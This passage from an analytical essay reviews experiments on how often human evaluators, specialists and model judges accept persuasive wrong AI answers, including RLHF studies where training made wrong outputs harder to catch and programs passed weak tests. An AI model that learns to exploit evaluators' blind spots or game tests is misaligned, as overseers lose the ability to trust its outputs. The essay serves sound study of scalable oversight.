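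Most of these workers also finished before the time limit. They typically answered within 54 to 69 seconds, depending on what they were shown, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, so they had little reason to take longer. Wen and colleagues' reading evaluators earned more and used their full three minutes, so the limit probably did constrain them.

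### What happens to the errors as time increases

A time limit is a fair substitute for a hard task only if the errors it causes resemble those that remain when time is ample. We can test this by measuring the false positive rate at several time limits. Here are three patterns that the results could follow, with invented numbers:

| False positive rate | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
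|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls towards zero | 60% | 45% | 15% | 2% |
| Levels off | 60% | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| Rises | 60% | 64% | 70% | 75% |

As evaluators get more time, the rate at which they accept wrong answers should fall towards zero if they can recognise the flaws and only need time to find them. This is mostly the case when they check a claim against a story. The rate should level off if they lack something that more time doesn't supply, such as expertise. Most non-experts still get questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, wrong after half an hour with a search engine. The rate could rise if evaluators are already inclined to believe the answer and can find plenty of material that seems to support it, as might happen when a lay person researches a legal question online.

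An experiment with only a three-minute limit would find 60% acceptance in all three cases. That would overestimate acceptance after two hours by 58 points in the first case and 15 in the second, and underestimate it by 15 in the third.

These are levels, whereas the experiments on RLHF measure a change in level, which a time limit can also distort. Suppose that evaluators approve a wrong output unless they find its flaw, and that finding it takes five minutes on average before RLHF and ten minutes afterwards, with the same chance of success in every minute. The share of wrong outputs approved after t minutes is then e^(−t/5) before training and e^(−t/10) after it. With a three-minute limit, training raises the false positive rate by 19 points, from 55% to 74%. The rise is 25 points with seven minutes and 5 points with thirty, and it almost disappears with an hour. The change in the model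 is the same throughout, since its flaws take twice as long to find, but the effect looks largest with a limit of a few minutes.

Wen and colleagues' reading task is probably close to this pattern. Someone who has finished the story starts from an error rate nearer 7% than 40%, so even quite persuasive arguments would probably leave the false positive rate well below the 65 to 70% that Wen and colleagues measured. The programming task is less clear. Wrong programs passed more of the evaluators' tests after RLHF, which fits the idea that their errors take longer to find. But more time would not have helped much if evaluators kept writing only simple tests. The time limit therefore probably inflates the programming result less than it inflates the reading results.

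### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people more time with questions that were hard for other reasons. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that almost nobody speaks. Each had two possible answers. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

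In Study 1, 192 people answered four questions each. They stated how likely each answer was, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then revised their estimate. They could not look anything up elsewhere. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question by choice, since the instructions allowed ten or more. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%.

Each participant received one question that the model had got wrong when asked directly beforehand. Participants finished with the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, so they agreed with the model's mistake in at most 62.5%. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies that participants were right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right. The formula given earlier then gives a d′ of about 0.6, which means that participants could only weakly distinguish right guesses from wrong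 ones.

Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught the model's mistakes. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although its initial guess was wrong. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both. Those 40 are about a fifth of the cases in which the model's initial guess was wrong.

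Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but these participants moved less towards the model's guess and, in an exploratory analysis, were more accurate when the guess was wrong. An opposing argument may therefore help people resist a wrong answer in a way that a few more minutes alone would not.

Study 2 gave participants much more time to check answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools. In total they did roughly 1,700 hours of research, compared with 150 hours of human evaluation in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.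 Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, and neither group did better than the model alone.

After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, than they had been just after reading them. This also happened in the second wave of the study, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer and explicitly allowed more than 20 minutes, although few people took longer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants who found support for any of the model's claims may have become surer of its conclusion too.

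Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Their research also made them more confident in the correct answer on average. But the model was right three times out of four, so people who became surer of whatever it told them would have shown the same improvement.

This is the closest of these results to a false positive rate that rises with time, but it differs in two ways. First, confidence can rise without a change in approval. Someone who goes from 60% to 80% sure of a wrong answer had already accepted it. Second, the research may have misled people for reasons unrelated to the model. GPT-4 may have got these questions wrong because the most easily found information points to the wrong answer, in which case that information would have misled people even if they had never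 seen GPT-4's reply.

Comparing people who do the same research with and without seeing the model's answer first would separate these explanations. Recchia and colleagues had ten people work without any AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everybody else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points against 4 to 6 for the others. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The model's answers may have pulled most people towards the same verdicts, helping the weaker researchers and holding back the stronger ones. This is only a suggestion, because the group was too small and was not part of the random assignment.

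### Did evaluators do better than simply agreeing?

Deference means accepting the model's answer without an independent check. It is a useful baseline because an evaluator who always defers is wrong exactly as often as the model is and has a false positive rate of 100%.

| Experiment | Time per question | Model right | Error rate from always agreeing | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, QuALITY, task-specific reward | 3 minutes | about half | about 50% | 42.9% before RLHF, 58.5% after |
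| Wen and colleagues, QuALITY, general reward | 3 minutes | about half | about 50% | 40.8% before RLHF, 48.2% after |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | up to 5 minutes | 59% | 41% | 23% |
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | no limit | 57% | 43% | 25% |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | about 7 minutes | 75% | 25% | 29% |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2 | about 20 minutes | 75% | 25% | 26% and 27% |

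On timed QuALITY, Wen and colleagues' evaluators did somewhat better than this baseline before RLHF. After RLHF, they did 2 points better than it under the general reward and about 8 points worse under the task-specific one. However, they were not simply deferring. The false positive rate is needed to show this, because when half of the outputs are right, someone who rejects everything or tosses a coin also errs half the time. Under the general reward, the published rates imply that evaluators approved roughly 74% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones. They still rejected more than a quarter of the outputs, but they were only slightly more likely to reject a wrong output than a right one.

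Recchia's participants had a harder baseline to beat. When the model is right 75% of the time, there are three right answers to reject by mistake for every wrong one to catch. The invented evaluator from earlier, who approves 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, beats deference when the model is right half the time, with an error rate of 30% against 50%. When the model is right 75% of the time, the same evaluator and deference both have an error rate of 25%. So evaluators may have learned something from checking even if they did no better than the model.

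Bowman's participants beat the baseline by a wide margin, even though those answering QuALITY questions had only two minutes more than Wen's evaluators. They could question the model, which had the story in the conversation. Asking for a quotation containing the answer and then checking it in the text worked well, and takes much less time than reading the story. Wen's evaluators judged a fixed argument from a model that had received only about a tenth of the story. Bowman's participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. A time limit of a few minutes can therefore be severe or quite mild, depending on whether the evaluator has a quick way to check.

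Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's conversations to see what explained this success. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody evaluates an argument, but it should work less well as models get better at answering the questions themselves. However, people may also have talked for longer about questions they found harder, which would produce the same pattern even if they weren't using this strategy.

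Timed QuALITY showed no such relationship, and participants averaged 4.5 messages in both cases. People lacking time and people lacking knowledge seem to have used the model differently. Bowman and colleagues noticed that MMLU participants often cross-examined the model by resetting the conversation and asking again. QuALITY participants seldom did, perhaps because of the time limit. If so, the limit made the questions harder but also took away a tactic that people could use on a question that was hard in itself.

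### Time pressure and reliance on advice

Research on AI advice in general supports the expectation that hurried people rely on it more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which 28 participants made estimates with an AI's advice, both with and without time pressure. Time pressure raised their average reliance on the advice from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). *Offloading Score* (2026) takes this connection as established enough to validate a new measure of reliance against it. Its participants had either one hour or four hours to build a web application using any AI tools they liked, and the measure was expected to give the one-hour group higher scores.

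In the pathology experiment, time pressure led to a small but statistically significant rise in overall reliance on AI advice. Such a rise would increase acceptance of good and bad advice alike. For persuasive wrong answers, we need to know whether time pressure makes people worse at telling good advice from bad.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) separates these possibilities, although it measured how long people took rather than assigning them a time. People who deliberated longer were more likely to keep to their own judgement when the AI was wrong, but also more likely to reject its advice when it was right. In the terms used earlier, they look stricter rather than more discerning. Participants with more at stake also deliberated longer, yet they tended, if anything, to accept more wrong advice. Since people may take longer over cases they find difficult or suspicious, these results don't show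 what would happen if an experimenter gave them more time.

Recchia and colleagues call for experiments that test whether extra time helps or harms evaluators whose initial belief is wrong. To measure the effect of RLHF, such an experiment should include outputs from before and after training, because the effect of interest is the difference between them. The time limits should also be far enough apart, since we would learn little from raising the limit from three minutes to five for a story that takes twenty to read.

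### Hurried annotators

One could reply that a short time limit is realistic because the people who rate outputs for training also work fast. Wen and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena visitors spending about a minute on a comparison, though they offer this as an illustration, not a measurement. If the figure is right, the experiment's three minutes is longer than those raters take. On this view, the experiment only needs to imitate the hurried ratings that reward models learn from, not hard tasks.

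This is a good reply about training data, but it only partly fits Wen and colleagues' design. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and only the later evaluators had one. Those evaluators are more like a user in a hurry, or a developer who relies on quick ratings to decide whether a new model is better than the last. Wen and colleagues warn in particular that such a developer could mistake rising approval for improvement in the model.

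The results are directly relevant to that developer, who has a fairly simple remedy: paying some people to check a sample of outputs slowly. The reading experiment gives no reason to think this would fail. Slower checking may not be enough for tasks that remain hard however long people spend on them, and Recchia's second study suggests it could even leave evaluators more confident in the wrong answers they accept.

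## Would experts be misled as often as lay evaluators?

The evaluators whom Wen and colleagues call expert were experienced readers hired online and students of computer science or electronic engineering. Professional code reviewers might have caught more of the wrong programs, and if so, the results would matter less where professionals do the checking. Specialists do seem to catch more errors than lay people, but they still accept some wrong answers. The comparisons between the two groups also do not measure whether training a model on human approval makes specialists worse at catching its errors.

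### What makes an evaluator an expert

"Expert" can mean that someone knows the subject, is good at checking answers, knows how models go wrong, or has a strong reason to get the verdict right. These often go together, but each affects an evaluator differently.

Subject knowledge raises sensitivity, because experts can recognise a false claim without looking it up and know which steps of an argument are likely to fail. It might also raise leniency, because experts who recognise a familiar approach may fill in a missing step without noticing that the text lacks it.

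People can be good at checking answers without knowing much about the subject. A good software tester knows that large random inputs expose errors that small ones don't, even when the program is for a field they have never studied. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators, by contrast, had studied computing but wrote mostly simple tests. Better checking should mainly raise evaluators' sensitivity.

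Someone who has read a lot of model output may know that models can confidently cite a paper for a result it doesn't contain. Such specific knowledge helps an evaluator tell right answers from wrong ones. But an evaluator who has only learned to distrust models will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, much as players of the *Bad News* game became sceptical of headlines in general.

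Motivation determines how much of this ability people use. A reviewer who would be blamed for an accident has reason to check thoroughly and to reject anything doubtful, so sensitivity should rise and leniency should fall. A reviewer with a backlog has reason to check quickly and accept doubtful answers.

### How much does knowing the subject help?

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) come close to isolating subject knowledge in *GPQA*, the set of graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. People with similar qualifications in other fields got 34% right, when guessing would give 25%, although they could search the web (but not use AI assistants) and spent more than half an hour per question on average. General ability, effort and web search therefore closed less than a quarter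 of the gap between guessing and the specialists' score.

The gap between experts and non-experts exists partly because the question writers were trying to stump non-experts. People also chose among four options without a model arguing for one of them, so the scores measure how much subject knowledge helps people find an answer, and only indirectly how well it protects them from a convincing wrong one.

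Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured that protection more directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
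| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well with right suggestions, so the most experienced radiologists were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious of the system. They still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Some of those mistakes may not have come from following the suggestion, since a radiologist can reject it and choose another wrong category. Even the inexperienced group had medical training, so specialists and lay people could differ more than the groups in the table do.

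The radiologists saw only a suggestion, whereas a language model also gives reasons. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that expertise matters for judging reasons too. In their example, technical vocabulary makes a diagnosis convincing to a lay reader, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning or invented content. They did not test this claim. If they are right, a model trained on lay approval could learn to use more technical language, which would do little to persuade a doctor.

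### Students and circuit problems

Students are between lay people and specialists. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates who were taking or had recently taken a course on digital circuits to judge models' answers to ten questions on the subject. For each question, the students compared answers from two of three models and chose the correct one, "both" or "none". All 21 of the models' answers to the first seven questions were wrong by the official solutions, but 68% of the students' judgments on those questions accepted an incorrect answer.

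Each judgment covered two answers, so this is not quite a false positive rate. The share of wrong answers accepted was presumably somewhere between 34%, if every student who accepted something accepted only one of the two, and 68%, if they always accepted both.

Several features of the study may have made the students more lenient. They knew which companies' models they were judging, chose the pair themselves, often because they were familiar with them, and earned nothing extra for accuracy. The standard was also strict. Another AI system, Perplexity, produced the reference verdicts by comparing the answers with the official solutions, and it gave no partial credit. Two of the seven questions asked for a circuit that divides a signal's frequency by five or by six. The models' designs would have worked but did not use the wiring that the question required, so a student who approved one had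 missed that constraint.

Every answer to those seven questions was wrong, so the 68% could mean either that students approve almost anything or that they can't tell good answers from bad. The study shows that some training in a subject isn't enough to protect people from being misled, at least when they have little reason to check. Thota and colleagues didn't include a group of instructors or working engineers, so the study doesn't show how much more training would help.

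### Translators and the claim of human parity

Machine translation had a similar dispute a few years earlier. In 2018, researchers at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did, based on bilingual evaluators' ratings of individual sentences. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) retested this claim with professional translators. The professionals preferred the human translation when they compared whole documents, but had no significant preference for it when they compared single sentences for accuracy of meaning.

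The sentence-level result is a reason to be cautious about relying on credentials. The evaluators were professionals in both conditions, but some mistakes, such as translating the same name in two different ways, can't be seen in a single sentence. The professionals could catch these only when they saw enough text. Similarly, a specialist who sees only a model's summary of a contract can't notice that it left out a clause.

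Professional training also mattered. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared professional translators with non-experts on the same claim. The professionals agreed with one another more and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Professionals with access to the full documents marked individual errors in translations by the best systems from a 2020 competition. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking and put human translations clearly ahead of machine translations. Crowd workers and professionals also rated translations on the same numerical scale, which separates the effect of the raters from that of the rating method.

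In this earlier work, which did not involve RLHF, lay raters who saw little context overrated machine output, and more skilled raters who saw more context corrected the estimate. This suggests that specialists would have a lower false positive rate than the evaluators Wen and colleagues studied, provided the specialists see everything they need.

### Mathematicians and model-written proofs

Mathematicians' mistakes are easier to study than those of most specialists because mathematicians have examined the work of frontier models in unusual detail. They did much of this through First Proof, a project that poses research questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not published. *First Proof* (2026) published the first ten questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted.

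OpenAI posted its attempts at all ten problems as the answers came out. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thought six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. In his post, as quoted by The Sociable, he credited "feedback from experts" and listed problem 2 first. Six days after posting the proofs, the company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it now believed its proof of problem 2 was incorrect, citing the official commentary and further analysis by the community.

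So a wrong proof passed some kind of expert review. It is hard to judge how serious a failure this was, because OpenAI didn't publish details such as who the experts were, how long they spent and whether any of them had approved that particular proof. Other mathematicians found the problem within a week. Scientific American reports that some other entries also looked credible, but experts began to question them almost as soon as the official answers appeared. Even specialists seem to find errors much more easily when they have the right answer to compare with.

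*RMA* (2026), a paper about a system for mathematical research, reports how often specialists disagree. At least three mathematicians judged each of the February proofs without knowing which system had written it. Of ten proofs labelled GPT-5.2R, they unanimously accepted three, unanimously rejected three and disagreed about four. When mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is correct, at least one of them is usually wrong, although they may have different standards for what counts as a gap.

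The mathematicians disagreed mostly about proofs from the better systems. Three of the six systems produced some proofs that the mathematicians unanimously accepted, and the mathematicians disagreed about 6 of these systems' 26 proofs. They unanimously rejected 29 of the 30 proofs from the other three systems and disagreed about the remaining one.

Even careful specialists could produce a disagreement rate of 6 in 26. If three people each err independently with probability e, the chance that they disagree is 3e(1 − e). An error rate of about 8% per person would produce the 23% observed here, and about 16% would produce the 40% observed for GPT-5.2R alone. Both are much lower than the evaluation error rates of 46 to 59% that Wen and colleagues found after RLHF, though the tasks are so different that the comparison is only suggestive. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent,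 but all three mathematicians might miss the same subtle flaw, and their unanimous approval would then conceal it. *RMA* cautions that the verdicts were given under time constraints and do not guarantee correctness.

### Referees under better conditions

First Proof tested four systems on ten new problems in June 2026, this time with formal refereeing (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three of the 30 specialists recruited as referees judged each of 39 solutions, without knowing which system had written it. The referees could ask one another clarifying mathematical questions. They evidently knew the answers, because in their reports they often compared a solution with the human one.

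The referees caught several kinds of confident error. One solution to a geometry problem quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had posed the problem. The theorem was almost the same as the statement to be proved, and the paper contained no such theorem. All three referees noticed. Another solution, to a problem about random processes, claimed to be complete but cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions. Those exceptions were what made the problem difficult. All three referees recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues think the error would have been hard for a non-expert to isolate, but they didn't test this with non-experts.

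The referees' reports suggest why specialists did well. Model-written proofs tended to explain routine steps at length and the hardest step only briefly, perhaps by attributing it to "standard arguments". A specialist goes straight to the hard step and sees that the argument for it is missing, but a reader who doesn't know which step is hard may take the detail elsewhere as a sign of care.

Even these referees had trouble with some solutions. One rejected proof relied on a claim about matroids, abstract structures that generalise linear independence. The solution cited sources for the claim, but the claim isn't in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, spent a lot of time trying to prove it, and debated whether the solution deserved rejection or major revision. Another referee approved a proof but warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

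A second panel's verdicts give a rough idea of how reliable these grades are. If a solution passes when it needs at most minor revisions, the four systems passed on 6, 5, 5 and 1 problems according to Abouzaid and colleagues, and on 7, 3, 3 and 1 according to *RMA*, whose own panel regraded them. The two panels presumably read the same solutions, since the reported costs of the runs are identical. If so, they disagreed about at least 5 of the 39 solutions. Some of those disagreements may be about how serious a gap was, since the pass mark lies between minor and major revisions. The second panel also worked for a team with a competing system, although it graded blind.

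None of these exercises gives a false positive rate for specialists, because the specialists' own verdict determines whether a proof is labelled correct. If every referee misses the same error, the proof counts as correct. Estimating the rate would require proofs with errors that the experimenters already knew about.

### Can a model judge stand in for a person?

Many experiments use a language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. The model could replace the specialist who decides whether an output is right, or the reader whose susceptibility the experiment is meant to measure. A model that is good at one of these jobs may be bad at the other, because the first requires accuracy and the second requires making the same mistakes as people.

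Some model judges agree with experts on what is correct about as well as experts agree with each other. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers proofs in graph theory, two human experts had agreement scores of 0.52 and 0.57 with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores between the experts and the model judge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. Similarly, in the translation study by Freitag and colleagues, some automatic measures of quality outperformed the crowd workers.

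High agreement on average can hide mistakes about particular outputs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between an automatic grader and human experts across 170 models. That is good enough to rank models roughly, but the paper recommends that humans verify individual grades. Individual mistakes matter for persuasive wrong answers, particularly if they cluster on the answers that sound best. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found some sign of such clustering. Its grader gave too much credit (10.8% of cases) about as often as too little (12.2%), so its average looked balanced, but it typically gave too much credit to sophisticated frameworks that were wrong. The grader was built on OpenAI's o3 model and made the most errors, 28.9%, on proofs that o3 had written.

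Model judges can be more lenient or harsher than people, so researchers can't simply correct for a consistent bias. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found them more lenient than human experts on university-level proofs, because they gave partial credit for valid statements even when a fatal error made the argument worthless. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the model marked students' proofs more harshly than people did. It agreed with graduate teaching assistants on 67% of marks for solution quality, whereas graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 87%. When the two groups of assistants disagreed, it was usually because one had missed an error. The model usually found the error but judged it more serious than they did.

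Giving the judge a correct solution helps, as it apparently helped the mathematicians. *RefGrader* (2025) found that model graders overrated weak proofs when grading in a single pass, and did substantially better with reference solutions and a multi-step grading procedure. But a reference can also lead a judge to reject correct answers that take a different approach. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematicians upheld 26 of the 29 errors that a model judge flagged in AI-written proofs. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a more extensive human one and treated an unnecessary case as missing.

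### Plausible explanations and model judges

Replacing a susceptible reader with a model judge is harder, because the model may be misled as often as people but in a different way. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer. The main set had 84 right and 96 wrong answers, and the average results were as follows.

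| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive | 87.4% | 70.1% |

An ordinary justification misled the judges as much as arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques. The judges accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. In signal-detection terms, they became more lenient by about 0.4 standard deviations, while their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) showed no clear change. An explanation taken from an unrelated question made them much stricter and an empty one made them slightly stricter, so an explanation had to support the answer at hand to make them more lenient.

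Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. A researcher who used only one of these two would have concluded that explanations were harmless or helpful.

Cai and colleagues' model judges accepted about 70% of wrong answers that came with an explanation, and Wen and colleagues' human evaluators approved wrong outputs at the same rate after the model producing them was trained with the general reward. But the people approved only about 74% of right outputs, so they could barely tell right from wrong, while the judges accepted 87% or 88% of right answers. Explanations made the judges accept more right and wrong answers alike, without reducing what ability they had to tell them apart. The experiments also made different comparisons, since Wen and colleagues compared explanations from before and after training, while Cai and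 colleagues compared answers with and without an explanation. The matching 70% is therefore no evidence that the models imitate people. Testing that would require both groups to judge the same items, but Cai and colleagues asked people only to rate the explanations' readability and coherence.

Better instructions helped some judges. Telling them to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and telling them to answer the question first raised it by 13%. With the first instruction, one judge gained 22.7 percentage points and another lost one point. Solving the problem first worked far better in Zhou's experiment, probably because Zhou's judge could solve nearly all the problems, while Cai's judges answered only 52% of the main questions correctly on average. But even on a set of easier questions, where the average accuracy of Cai's judges was 93%,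 persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

A model judge is therefore reasonable for comparing many outputs on a task if someone has already compared its verdicts with people's on that task, separately for right and wrong answers. The judge should also come from a different family than the model under test and play no part in that model's training. Experiments still need people to measure how often a person would be misled, because a model judge can't yet show this.

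A model can also help human evaluators without replacing them. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges saw a model's summary of possible issues with each proof and reported that it made them faster and better at detecting errors. The summary gives evaluators some of the familiarity with typical errors that they would otherwise have to acquire. The benefit is self-reported, though, and evaluators might check less carefully for issues the summary leaves out.

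### Would experts remove the effect, or move it?

We don't know how often specialists accept wrong answers after a model's training. If they accept only 5%, the training can't have raised that rate by more than 5 points. But evidence from radiology suggests the rate can be well above 5% when specialists work quickly and someone has already suggested an answer. The second First Proof batch gives some support to the view that specialists would remove the effect, because its referees caught errors that might have got past most readers. However, those referees knew the right answer, expected errors and had colleagues in the room. A specialist who reviews a new result has only some of these advantages.

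The competing view is that specialists are misled too, but on harder tasks, where they are as helpless as lay people are on easier ones. Some evidence fits this view. Mathematicians disagreed mostly about proofs from stronger systems, and some model-assisted work is already too large for anyone to check quickly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a heavily AI-assisted proof about the equations of fluid flow that comes with about 600,000 lines of formal code. Nobody had independently checked the proof when the paper appeared. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But the rating forms also changed between rounds, so task difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

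Specialists who catch more wrong answers on a given task reduce the harm on that task, even if they do no better on harder ones. Some checks don't depend on how convincing an argument is. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step of a formal proof, will reject an invalid step however persuasively it is presented. People must still confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

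Scoring rules can reduce the number of persuasive wrong answers that reach specialists. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that in First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank one scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems under this rule. Other systems answered more problems and did better, and the best got nine right, so abstaining lowers a system's score if it could have found the answer.

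How often specialists would be misled depends largely on whether they only judge the final outputs or also supply the training reward. If lay ratings shape the training and specialists check the result, many of the model's learned tricks should fail, since specialists are less prone to the lay raters' mistakes. If specialists' ratings shape the training, the model will be rewarded for whatever errors specialists overlook. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the testing habits of less skilled evaluators shaped the reward in a similar way. A version with professional testers would probably start from a much lower false positive rate, but training might still raise it.

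For research-level work, developers can probably afford specialists to audit samples of a model's output long before they can afford enough of them to train it. First Proof needed 30 specialists to judge 39 proofs, while Wen and colleagues' general reward model learned from tens of thousands of comparisons.

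## How much does the result depend on what is counted as correct?

To measure a false positive rate, researchers must first decide which outputs are wrong. Wen and colleagues relied on tests for the programs and on earlier readers' votes for the reading questions. Both can be mistaken. An evaluator who approves a right answer that was labelled wrong will seem to have been misled, so such errors can exaggerate the effect of training. Errors in the other direction can hide the effect, because an evaluator who accepts a wrong answer labelled right will seem to have judged well.

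### Programs that pass every test and are still wrong

A program can pass all the unit tests for a problem and still fail on an input they don't cover. Tests that expose errors are expensive and slow to write (Hort and Moonen, 2025, *Codehacks*), so most problems have too few of them.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system for programming contests, estimates how often programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. The researchers chose 50 problems for which a small model had produced at least one program that passed every test, then examined one such program per problem by hand. Of these programs, 60% were wrong and another 10% were right but too slow for the problem's limits.

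The share among Wen and colleagues' programs is probably lower, because the small model had up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. If a problem is so hard that only one attempt in 10,000 is right, and five wrong attempts pass the tests by luck, most of the programs that pass are wrong. On a problem the model solves half the time, correct programs vastly outnumber wrong ones that pass. Allowing 10,000 attempts brings in many hard problems, whereas evaluators in the main experiment judged one program per problem from each version of the model.

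Better tests can greatly reduce the share of passing programs that are wrong. The AlphaCode researchers also built their own data set, and its original tests had much the same weakness as those in APPS, with 62% of the passing programs they examined being wrong. They generated more tests by slightly altering existing inputs, for example by increasing a number or swapping two characters, and checked that 30 correct programs all gave the same output for each new input. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 12 to about 200, and the share of passing programs that were wrong fell to 4%. Someone could do the same for APPS and relabel Wen and colleagues' programs without collecting new human verdicts.

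Some APPS problems may have far fewer tests than the average of 34. If a problem had only the two tests used in the training reward, the reward and the gold label would be identical, and any program that exploited the reward would count as correct.

### Tests that reject right programs

Tests can also be too strict. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model edits a project's code to fix an issue, and the fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task description left open, such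 as a function with a particular name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

The audited problems were the ones most likely to have such flaws. If all the others were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated 5 to 10%.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers working with AI agents judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% to be. The two groups differed most about tests that were too weak, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the reviewers with agents in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum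 post about an independent audit of the whole benchmark, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

These are shares of flawed problems, which can be much higher than the share of mislabelled outputs. A test that requires a certain function name rejects right solutions that use another name, but it also correctly rejects many wrong ones. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, comes closer to measuring the share of mislabelled outputs. METR asked maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 31 patches (proposed code changes) that the tests had rejected. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%. Maintainers may also have turned down some patches that worked but were badly written.

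None of these audits covered APPS, which is probably less prone to this problem. Its tests mostly check what a program outputs for a given input, so they rarely depend on how the programmer organised the code. A test could still reject a correct program if the problem has several valid answers and the test accepts only one.

### What maintainers would accept

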